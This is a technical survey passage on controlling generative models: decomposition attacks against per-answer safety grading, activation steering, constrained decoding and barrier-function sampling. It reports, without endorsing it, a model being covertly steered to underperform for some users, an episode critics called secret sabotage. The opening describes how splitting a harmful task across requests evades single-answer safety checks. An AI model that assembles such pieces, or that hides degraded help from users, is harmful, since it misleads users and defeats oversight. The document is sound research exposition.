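Answers that are each safe can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose a harmful procedure has eight essential steps, and the safety model gives the top score, $s = 1$, to any answer that reveals no more than two. Four well-chosen requests would then produce all eight steps in answers that each get the top score. Safe-completion training computes the reward from one prompt and one answer at a time, so it does not penalize an answer for adding to what a user has already collected elsewhere. OpenAI's evaluation also graded each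 answer separately, so it would not have detected the problem.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains why judging each request better can't stop an attacker who splits a harmful task into pieces. A request for one piece may look exactly like ordinary use, so refusing such requests harms honest users and answering them may help an attacker. The operator has to connect requests, which an attacker can make harder by spreading them over several accounts. If the operator responds by grouping requests more loosely, it may mistake unrelated harmless requests for parts of a plan and wrongly block more of them.

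Refusal training doesn't prevent this either, since a refusal-trained model fully answers any piece that looks innocent. It is safer only when the developer is willing to have the model refuse a whole subject, which leaves an attacker nothing to combine. Partial answers lose some of that protection but are useful to everyone else. The studies described here don't measure this loss, which probably varies by subject. Ten overviews of how car thieves work may reveal little more than one does, whereas ten partial answers about a laboratory method could fill each other's gaps.

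OpenAI has since added measures that cover more than a single answer. It tests Astra on long conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no one message reveals the user's intent. It runs these tests both with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This targets the restriction more finely, since other users keep the more generous answers, but a researcher flagged by mistake loses help across a whole field. It also does little against an attacker whose accounts OpenAI can't connect.

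## Changing a model's activations while it runs

Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so an operator can use it for one customer and not the next, and can adjust its strength without retraining. In principle, the pharmacy could steer the model strongly toward plain Spanish for the public and less strongly for a hospital pharmacist. It is less clear how much else changes when an operator adjusts the steering.

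### From examples to a direction

The usual recipe starts with two sets of examples, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't. Engineers run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $v$, which software adds to the activations $h$ at each token:

$$v = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

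Here $\alpha$ is the strength. A real layer has thousands of activations, but this example uses three. If the activations average $(2, 0, 5)$ for plain texts and $(1, 0, 1)$ for technical texts, then $v = (1, 0, 4)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of $(1, 3, 2)$ become $(1.5, 3, 4)$, and the remaining layers use these new values. A negative $\alpha$ would push the text towards technical language.

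The recipe relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A probe relies on much the same idea, but it only reads the activations.

Building a vector doesn't take many examples. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built one for honesty from 50 scenarios. In each, Llama 3.3 70B has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered once with a system prompt to report truthfully and once with a system prompt to deflect. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations and used its weights as the vector, which was close to the difference between the two sets' averages.

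How well steering works depends heavily on the layer. A similar vector for compassion worked best at layer 29 of the model's 80. Just beyond layer 30, high steering strengths badly damaged the text.

### Moving a whole distribution

Adding the same vector to every activation, regardless of its starting value, pushes some activations to values that the model rarely or never produced in training, and later layers may handle those values badly. Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple designed Activation Transport to avoid this. It draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

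Suppose one activation has a mean of 2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1 on technical text, and a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.5 on plain text. For bell-shaped distributions with means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and spreads $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the best map is

$$T(a) = m_b + \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}(a - m_a)$$

A value of 3 lies one spread above the technical mean of 2. The map turns it into $5 + 0.5 \times (3 - 2) = 5.5$, which is one spread above the plain mean of 5. Adding only the difference between the means would give 6, which is two spreads above the plain mean and seldom occurs in plain text.

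The strength setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the old value with the new one:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the value 3 becomes 5.5, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it becomes 4.25. Unlike $\lambda$, the $\alpha$ in the usual recipe has no upper limit, so engineers have to search for a suitable value each time.

Linear-AcT, the version that Apple tested most, estimates the map by sorting the recorded values in each set, pairing them in order from smallest to largest, and fitting a straight line through the pairs. When the data are plentiful and bell-shaped, this gives nearly the same answer as the formula. The method fits a separate line for each activation and works through the model layer by layer, because a change in one layer alters what the next one receives. Applying each line takes only a multiplication and an addition, so software can merge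 it into the model's existing calculations and steer the model without extra computation.

To test the method on text, Rodríguez and colleagues gave two small models 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic language. At full strength, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and from 5.80% to 1.35% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. A plain mean shift reduced toxicity about as much, to 0.54% and 1.38%, so correcting for the spread made almost no difference to toxicity here.

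The correction mattered more when the researchers used steering to add something. They steered Gemma 2 towards seven concepts, and each appeared most often at a $\lambda$ of about 1, in roughly 87% of the generated sentences. A mean shift peaked at a strength of about 2.5, and a rival method at about 5. The advantage of Activation Transport is therefore mostly that full strength has the same effect across tasks. The method also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, from 21.1% to 26.0% for Gemma 2 and from 25.5% to 33.2% for Llama 3. The mean shift achieved most of that gain too.

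Rodríguez and colleagues used the same method on two image models, SDXL and a version of FLUX, to apply styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour. At $\lambda = 1$, a classifier recognised the requested style in about 95% of SDXL's images, up from about 12%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The method could also remove objects. Image models often draw an object that the prompt tells them to leave out. For example, SDXL put a pink elephant beside a plate of food when the prompt called the elephant "missing". The elephant gradually disappeared as $\lambda$ rose.

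In these results, raising $\lambda$ changes the output in the intended direction, but $\lambda$ only sets how far the activations move. Half strength moves each activation half of the way, which doesn't make a picture half as cyberpunk or a text half as plain. Anyone who wants a specific amount of an effect still has to find the right $\lambda$ by testing.

### Steering images only when they look unsafe

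A steering vector that is always on also changes harmless outputs. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this with two newer image models, Z-Image and Infinity. When they kept Linear-AcT on for every prompt, Infinity produced no unsafe images, but only because it was producing little more than noise. Its average CLIP score on harmless prompts, which measures how well a picture matches its description, fell from 0.33 to 0.07.

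This looks very different from Apple's results with styles. One possible reason is that "unsafe" covers nudity, gore, hate symbols and theft, which a single straight-line map may not handle together. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Chrabąszcz and colleagues restricted the task to sexual content, the best Linear-AcT setting still left Infinity with a CLIP score of only 0.15. The models and steered layers also differed from Apple's, so it is hard to tell what made the difference.

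Conditional steering tries to avoid the damage by acting only when a condition is met. The researchers' version, Conditioned Activation Transport, changes a layer's activations $z$ as follows:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, C(\bar z)\,\bigl(T(\bar z) - \bar z\bigr)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the layer's average activation over all tokens, and $T$ maps unsafe activations to safe ones. The gate $C$ is 1 if the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. When $C$ is 0, the layer stays unchanged. The software checks the gate at every steered layer because unsafe features may emerge only deep in the network.

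The researchers trained the system on 2,300 pairs of closely matched prompts. For instance, one prompt describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, and its partner describes the same tattoo with a swastika in the centre. The map $T$ is a small neural network, so it can be nonlinear. Training also penalises it for moving activations that are already safe.

The gate needs a boundary around the unsafe activations. An older method draws a box, using the range of each activation separately. The new gates also account for how activations vary together, and one of them draws an ellipsoid. For example, a box around people's heights and weights would include someone extremely tall and extremely light, although almost nobody fits that description, while a tilted ellipse would leave that person out.

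| Model | Steering | Gate | Unsafe images | CLIP score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | None | – | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image | Mean shift | Box | 9.6% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image | Neural-network map | None | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | None | – | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | Linear-AcT | None | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Infinity | Mean shift | None | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Neural-network map | Box | 4.8% | 0.32 |

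The neural-network map gave the best balance on both models, but neither result used one of the paper's new gates. On Z-Image it worked best with no explicit gate, so the penalty for moving safe activations probably explains most of that result. On Infinity it worked best with the older box gate. The ellipsoidal gate left 34.8% of Z-Image's pictures unsafe, about the same as no steering, which suggests that it rarely opened.

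The lead over a simple mean shift is also small on Z-Image. The percentages are out of 230 test prompts, so the neural-network map produced 16 unsafe images and the mean shift produced 22. The gap was wider on Infinity, with 11 unsafe images compared with 28. An automatic classifier judged which images were unsafe, with no human check. Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out that averaging over the whole picture could hide a small unsafe detail, and that attackers may find prompts that get past the steering.

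### Correcting one token at a time

Herbster and colleagues apply a similar condition to text, but they check every token separately. For each token, they calculate how far the activations lie along the honesty direction $\hat v$, which gives a single number $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $m$, the software moves the token to a target value $s$ taken from honest answers:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m, \qquad h' = h \quad \text{otherwise}$$

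Suppose honest answers average 5 on this scale, dishonest ones average −3, the threshold is 1 and the target is 5. A token at −2 is below the threshold and moves to 5, while a token at 3 does not move. Fixed steering at a strength of 1 would add the full gap of 8 to both, taking the first to a reasonable 6 but the second to 11, far above the normal range for honest text. Herbster and colleagues also tested a gentler version that reflects a token across the threshold. It would move −2 to 4, and a borderline 0.5 only to 1.5.

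The researchers tested all three methods on Llama 3.3 and on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. At their best settings, all three methods restored much of Llama 3.3's lost honesty, with scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, and the text remained coherent. But fixed steering lowered Llama's scores on three tests of general ability, even at the strengths the researchers had chosen as best. It also made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Of the three methods, the reflecting version did the least damage.

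In one case, the version with a fixed target lowered Llama's general ability when steering it towards honesty. Ordinary text often lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the software treated harmless text as dishonest and corrected it, much as a filter wrongly flags acceptable text.

The same honesty vector worked well outside its training scenarios. With the fixed target, it raised Llama's score on MASK, a standard honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2%. It also raised the score of a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, from 46.2% to 79.4%. In a version of the game *Among Us*, where hidden impostors have to lie to win, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. That result is impressive for safety research but a serious side effect for someone running the game, because the steering does not distinguish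 lies that are part of the game from lies that deceive a customer.

These experiments also cover a case where a better prompt doesn't help, because the system prompt or the fine-tuning caused the problem.

### How much else steering changes

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, a test suite that Yang, Jiang and colleagues published in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* in October 2026. It compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using 15 metrics. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model express various concepts in its answers to ordinary requests, and most methods were tested on up to 500 concepts. The researchers then measured fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and truthfulness, and combined eleven of the metrics into one side-effect score.

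In both models, every steering method that produced a stronger effect than the main prompting method also caused more side effects. The best steering method, A-PSR, had a clearly stronger effect than this prompting method, but side effects generally grew with strength. A smaller experiment with 50 concepts on the 2-billion-weight model shows the trade-off in more detail. Each answer got 0 to 2 points for how clearly it expressed the concept and 0 to 2 for how well it addressed the original request.

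| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The plain difference of averages added little of the concept here and made the answers less relevant, and the damage more than doubled when the user wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The pharmacy's customers write in Spanish, so it would have to build and test its vector in Spanish. Methods that learn their vector by training did better than simple averages. A-PSR also adjusts its strength from token to token.

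A language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, and these prompts worked much better than a fixed template. So steering didn't beat carefully written prompts, which are a stricter standard than ordinary ones.

SteerScope's score gives every side effect equal weight, although the pharmacy would care much more about a wrong dose than a clumsy sentence. SteerScope also tests every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, whereas Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor record to badly chosen layers and training data. The suite leaves out Activation Transport, Conditioned Activation Transport and the method of Herbster and colleagues, which were all designed to limit the kind of damage that SteerScope measures.

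*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared Linear-AcT with prompting on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. On AxBench, an earlier steering test that asks for concepts much as SteerScope does, Gemma 2 scored 1.03 out of 2 with a prompt and 0.48 with Linear-AcT. On personality traits, Linear-AcT scored 76.7 out of 100 and the prompt 70.4. On emotions, Linear-AcT scored 51.6, the prompt 76.7, and the researchers' own steering method 89.4. Steering may therefore suit a mood or manner better than a particular subject. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the prompt was one short instruction, while the team tuned each steering method separately for every concept. Most of the researchers work at a company, Tavus, and they were testing their own method.

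### Why one change brings others with it

The examples used to build a vector are one source of side effects. If most of the pharmacy's plain-language examples are about painkillers, the difference of averages will capture the topic of painkillers as well as plain language. Adding it would make answers about eye drops plainer, but would also push them towards the topic of painkillers.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by deliberately taking about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of ordinary steering fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector pointed almost entirely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) Their remedy compares the target concept with many others:

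$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar S_{\text{others}}, \qquad v = P\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{all}})$$

Each $S$ measures how strongly the activations vary in each direction, and $r$ sets the weight on variation in the other concepts. $P$ keeps only the directions where $A$ is largest, which are those where the target varies much more than the other concepts. With this filter, the similarity to the topic fell to 0.071 and the score was 0.543, even with the lopsided examples.

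Cleaner examples can't remove every side effect, because some behaviours are connected inside the model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped these connections for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They built a vector for each behaviour and kept the ones that worked reliably (52, 52 and 47 in the three models). They applied each vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and a language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

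In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested, steering one measurably changed the other. On average, each steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical change was small, about 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the largest in the smallest model exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

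Many of these side effects follow one pattern, with about 64% of the variation lying along a line from long, helpful elaboration to short, bare answers. For example, a vector that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it explain more and write more. The pharmacy wants plain answers under 100 words, so it would need to check whether its vector for plainness also makes them longer.

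### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two vectors is a poor guide to whether steering with one will change the behaviour linked to the other. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in this coupling, and ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19%. Engineers often compare a new vector with the one for refusal and expect refusals to stay the same if the two point in very different directions, but low similarity did not guarantee this.

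Part of the reason is that steering towards one trait often affects a second trait differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of traits with a clear effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

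The researchers built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

The engineer plans to add the vector $v_i$. $W$ estimates what it becomes a few layers later, where the probe $r_j$ detects behaviour $j$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the estimate and the probe entry by entry and adding the results. A positive total predicts more of behaviour $j$, and a negative total predicts less. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the predicted effect of $i$ on $j$ can differ from that of $j$ on $i$. The method learns $W$ and the probes from ordinary, unsteered answers.

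The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it predicted to be in the largest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction was right for 50% to 58%. The forecast was worse at predicting size, and knowing how easily each behaviour changes in general helped more. Its ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at only about 0.27 to 0.39, although repeated measurements agreed closely. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes couldn't read reliably. A developer could use the forecast to choose which side effects to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

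Language models produced all the scores. Scores from two of the models agreed closely, but human raters confirmed the ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours they checked. The 67 behaviours may therefore be less distinct to a human reader than the models' scores suggest.

The unintended changes can also be dangerous. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector derived from one narrow task can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated fields.

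### Whether the dial is worth its cost

Steering strength can take any value, whereas a prompt has no setting between one wording and the next. In the GenCtrl experiments, small models prompted for a particular degree of formality often missed it even after several attempts. Ong and colleagues found that scores changed almost in a straight line with steering strength, as long as the steering wasn't strong enough to break the text. An engineer could therefore measure a few strengths and work out which one gives the desired amount. The usable range varies between behaviours and models, so each vector would need its own scale. None of these studies asked for a series of exact amounts and reported how far steering missed them, as GenCtrl did for prompts, so the calibration of steering is still mostly untested.

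Fifty scenarios were enough to produce a useful honesty vector, and adding a vector takes almost no computing power. Finding out what else the vector does takes far more work. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered answers for each model to map the side effects, while they trained their forecast on 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary ones. A developer who changes the model would probably have to repeat much of this work. Every step also requires access to the model's internals.

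Most of the evidence on side effects comes from models with 2 to 12 billion weights. Herbster and colleagues showed that steering also works at 70 billion, and that selective steering can preserve most general ability, but they tested for far fewer side effects. Nothing so far suggests that using a larger model solves the problem. SteerScope's conclusion was the same at both model sizes it tested. In the forecasting study, the 12-billion-weight Gemma model had about 32 side effects for each steered behaviour, compared with about 22 in the 4-billion-weight version.

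There is little public evidence of developers using steering in products. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a model it was selling to the public, described a safeguard that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The passage, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, lists "steering vectors" as one of several possible methods, along with changing the prompt and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users would not be able to see when it was active.

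Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company soon dropped the policy of hidden limits. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this took less than 48 hours. The quoted wording doesn't establish whether Anthropic ever used steering on real traffic or relied on one of the other methods instead. Anthropic also said that it expected minimal effects on the model's other behaviour. That may be true of a large model steered rarely and carefully, but the quoted passage gives no measurements, and the studies of smaller models give reason to ask for them.

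The dispute was mainly about secrecy, which steering makes easy. A user who gets a refusal knows that the answer was withheld and can rephrase the question or complain, but a steered answer looks like any other. If a supplier secretly steered the pharmacy's model away from detailed medical advice, the pharmacist would see only vaguer replies and might conclude that the model wasn't very good.

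## Restricting what can be sampled

Restricting what a model can sample can reduce the probability of an unwanted output to exactly zero, which prompts, training and steering cannot do. It excludes outputs by construction, whereas GenCtrl's guarantees are statistical estimates of which outputs users can reach. However, the developer must state the requirement formally enough for software to check it while the model is still producing the output.

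### Forbidding tokens

At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a formal rule. The rule may be a grammar, which defines the valid strings of a language, or a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the values each may take. Most schemas describe JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. If the pharmacy's assistant could reserve medicines, it might write `{"medicine": "ibuprofen", "boxes": 2}`.

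A parser, a program that tracks where a text stands in a grammar, works out which tokens can come next. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in A} p(y')} \ \text{ if } y \in A, \qquad q(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability for token $y$, and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the grammar forbids the first. The other two add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 gives new probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

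If the shop has seven boxes left, the schema can limit the "boxes" field to the numbers 1 to 7, so the assistant can't reserve eight even if the customer insists. Dai and colleagues considered it unsafe to leave this kind of structural constraint to a prompt.

The software that restricts sampling needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) therefore ruled out the method for hosted services such as OpenAI's, which didn't provide them. Several providers now apply the constraint themselves, so a customer only has to send the schema.

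### How masking distorts the model's preferences

The parser checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 but leads to a valid output only 1% of the time, while token B has a probability of 0.1 and leads to one 90% of the time. Valid outputs that start with A have a total probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and those that start with B have $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. A valid output should therefore start with A only $0.009/0.099$, or about 9%, of the time. But both tokens are permitted, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and the model samples A 90% of the time. Masking then forces the model to finish a text that it would rarely have completed correctly without the mask.

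Masking can enforce a grammar but make a model worse at following the user's instruction. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with Mixtral, an open language model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permitted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, and the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The share fell because the model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and after that the only permitted string was 00000.

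To get the right probabilities, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by $\Phi(y)$, the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid output without any masking:

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\,\Phi(y)$$

Masking treats $\Phi$ as 1 for every permitted token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that this gives the right probabilities only when $\Phi$ is the same for all permitted tokens. They also prove that, for grammars in general, computing $\Phi$ exactly is as hard as counting problems that have no known fast method.

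The distortion was measured on Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, and reached 0.996 on nested brackets. The bracket result is less serious than its size suggests, because without masking the model would have written a valid sequence only about once in ten million attempts. The distribution that masking should reproduce therefore describes the model's behaviour only in extremely rare cases. Correcting the distortion is more useful when the model has sensible preferences among the valid outputs.

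### Restoring those preferences

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, where the model generates outputs without restriction and the software discards the invalid ones. This takes two attempts on average if half the outputs are valid, but it is impractical if only one in ten million is valid, because it then takes ten million attempts on average.

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and learns from each output. After producing 00000 once, it can calculate that the model rarely completes a valid string after a first 0, so it makes that digit less likely next time. With enough samples, it converges on the right distribution. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and that it becomes very slow when there are many errors. Their method allows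 some distortion to reduce resampling.

Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce SHIM, which trains a small model to estimate $\Phi$ from the candidate token and the parser's current state, which the masking software has already computed. SHIM needs 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and at most five minutes to fit the small model. It only reweights permitted tokens, so it keeps the formal guarantee.

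On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, a simple version of SHIM was on average less than a quarter as far from the right distribution as masking was. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoided choices that lead to long, forced endings. ASAp did worse than masking on average, but the researchers limited it to 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence would have taken too long.

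The gap in running time was much larger for SQL database queries. With the full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. SHIM's accuracy is less certain on SQL, since the test covered only four queries and plain masking did best on one of them.

*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask applied and bases rewards on complete outputs, so the model learns which permitted tokens lead to good results. This gives up one of constrained decoding's main advantages, which is that it leaves the weights unchanged.

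### How often the guarantee holds

Constrained decoding guarantees only that the output follows the rules the software enforces, and software often supports only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on about 10,000 schemas, mostly from real applications. The table gives the share of schemas for which each system produced a valid output.

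| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| Kubernetes (server software) | 56% | 91% | 21% |
| GitHub, medium difficulty | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% |

The researchers ran Guidance, an open-source tool, on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. OpenAI's service used a different model, so its figures aren't directly comparable. The service scored low mostly because it rejected schemas it didn't support. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all the ones it accepted. When it rejects a schema, the developer at least knows that valid output isn't guaranteed.

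Software that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is more dangerous than software that rejects a schema it can't fully enforce. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, the tool XGrammar let invalid outputs through in 38 categories, while another tool, Guidance, did so in one. Both have probably improved since early 2025, but developers should still check the finished output with a separate validator.

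The delay also depends on the tool. For simple function calls, a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints. With the tool Outlines, it took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus about 3.5 seconds of preparation. With Guidance, another tool, it took 6.4 milliseconds, because when only one continuation is possible, such as the name of a required field, Guidance can insert the text without running the model.

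According to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a newer method approaches the speed of unconstrained generation but must be prepared in advance for each grammar and vocabulary. That suits a reservation form that never changes. The pharmacy's stock changes with every sale, so the pharmacy may do better to let the schema accept any whole number and have the reservation system check that number against the stock. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) offers another solution for rules that change often, one that needs much less preparation.

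### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

Geng and colleagues tested constrained decoding on three reasoning tasks and found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did at least as well with each of four constraint tools as without one. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the tool.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did find that requiring a format made models perform worse, but most of the drop came from asking for the format in the prompt. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON and three other formats. Across the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), average accuracy on the reasoning tasks was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it.

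The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest loss in Lee's experiment appears only in comparison with free text. The results still differ on the smaller effect of the constraint itself, perhaps because the models, tasks and formats were different. Either way, the distortion from masking is real but doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. Enforcement also raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, a large gain compared with the 1.6-point loss in accuracy. The share didn't reach 100%, possibly because some answers hit the length limit before their closing bracket.

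Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having the model answer in free text and then convert the answer. This significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason at length before its formatted answer produced a larger average gain, but it significantly worsened 11 comparisons and didn't solve the problem for writing. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that the damage comes from making a model write in the required format before it has finished reasoning, and that models with capacity to spare avoid it. That study didn't test constrained decoding itself.

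Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did better, scoring slightly higher on average when the prompt asked for a format than they did in free text. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced it to use XML, another data format. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution. It didn't have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had focused on that format. A developer who uses JSON with a recent model and lets it reason first can expect little loss, though three commercial models are too few to be sure.

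### A narrowing region for images and movements

A diffusion model adjusts continuous values such as the brightness of pixels, so it has no list of next tokens to mask. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) adapts a method from control theory that engineers use to keep machines within safe limits. The developer writes a barrier function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the output $x$ meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't.

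Generation starts from random noise, which almost never meets the requirement, and forcing it to comply at once would ruin the picture. The method therefore adds an allowance $\epsilon$, which is large enough to cover the initial violation and shrinks to zero by the last step:

$$\tilde h_k = h(x_k) + \epsilon_k \ge 0$$

The steps count down from $K$ to 0. As the allowance shrinks, the permitted region narrows until it contains only outputs that meet the original requirement.

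Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ must end at 0.5 or less, so $h = 0.5 - x$. If the initial noise sets $x$ to 2.5, then $h = -2$ and the allowance starts at 2. Over four equal steps, the limit on brightness falls from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. At each step, the software calculates where the model would move the pixel, including that step's random noise. If the result is 1.8 and the limit is 2, the software leaves it unchanged. If the next result is 1.7 and the limit is 1.5, the software lowers the pixel to 1.5, the smallest correction that meets the limit.

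The full method also limits how quickly the sample may approach the boundary:

$$\tilde h_{k-1} \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\alpha$ is a setting, with $\alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$. If $\tilde h$ is nonnegative at one step, it must be nonnegative at every later step. The allowance is zero at the end, so $h(x_0) \ge 0$. The proof holds for any shape of permitted region and any random noise, because the software computes the correction after the noise is known.

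Gadginmath and colleagues also limit how far the corrections can shift the model's outputs from their original distribution:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta t\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two distributions, $u_k$ is the correction and $g_k$ is the noise level. When the noise is ten times stronger, a correction of the same size adds a hundredth as much to the bound. It therefore makes sense to correct the sample early, before its details have formed.

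### What the tests showed

In one test, an existing model generated images of bedrooms that had to contain a particular window in a fixed place. The window appeared as required, with a plausible room around it. Across 500 images for each setting, the rest of the picture kept about 90% of its usual diversity. The corrections increased generation time by about 13%.

Another test used a model that plans movements for a robot arm pushing a block. Sudden changes of direction can damage motors, so the barrier function limited the average jerkiness of each plan. Over 100 simulated runs, the original model broke the limit 14 times per run on average, while the corrected one never did. Both were equally good at the task, but the corrections increased planning time from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The method also made a third model's simulated paths obey the equations of a chaotic physical system. Without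 corrections, the paths looked right but didn't follow the equations.

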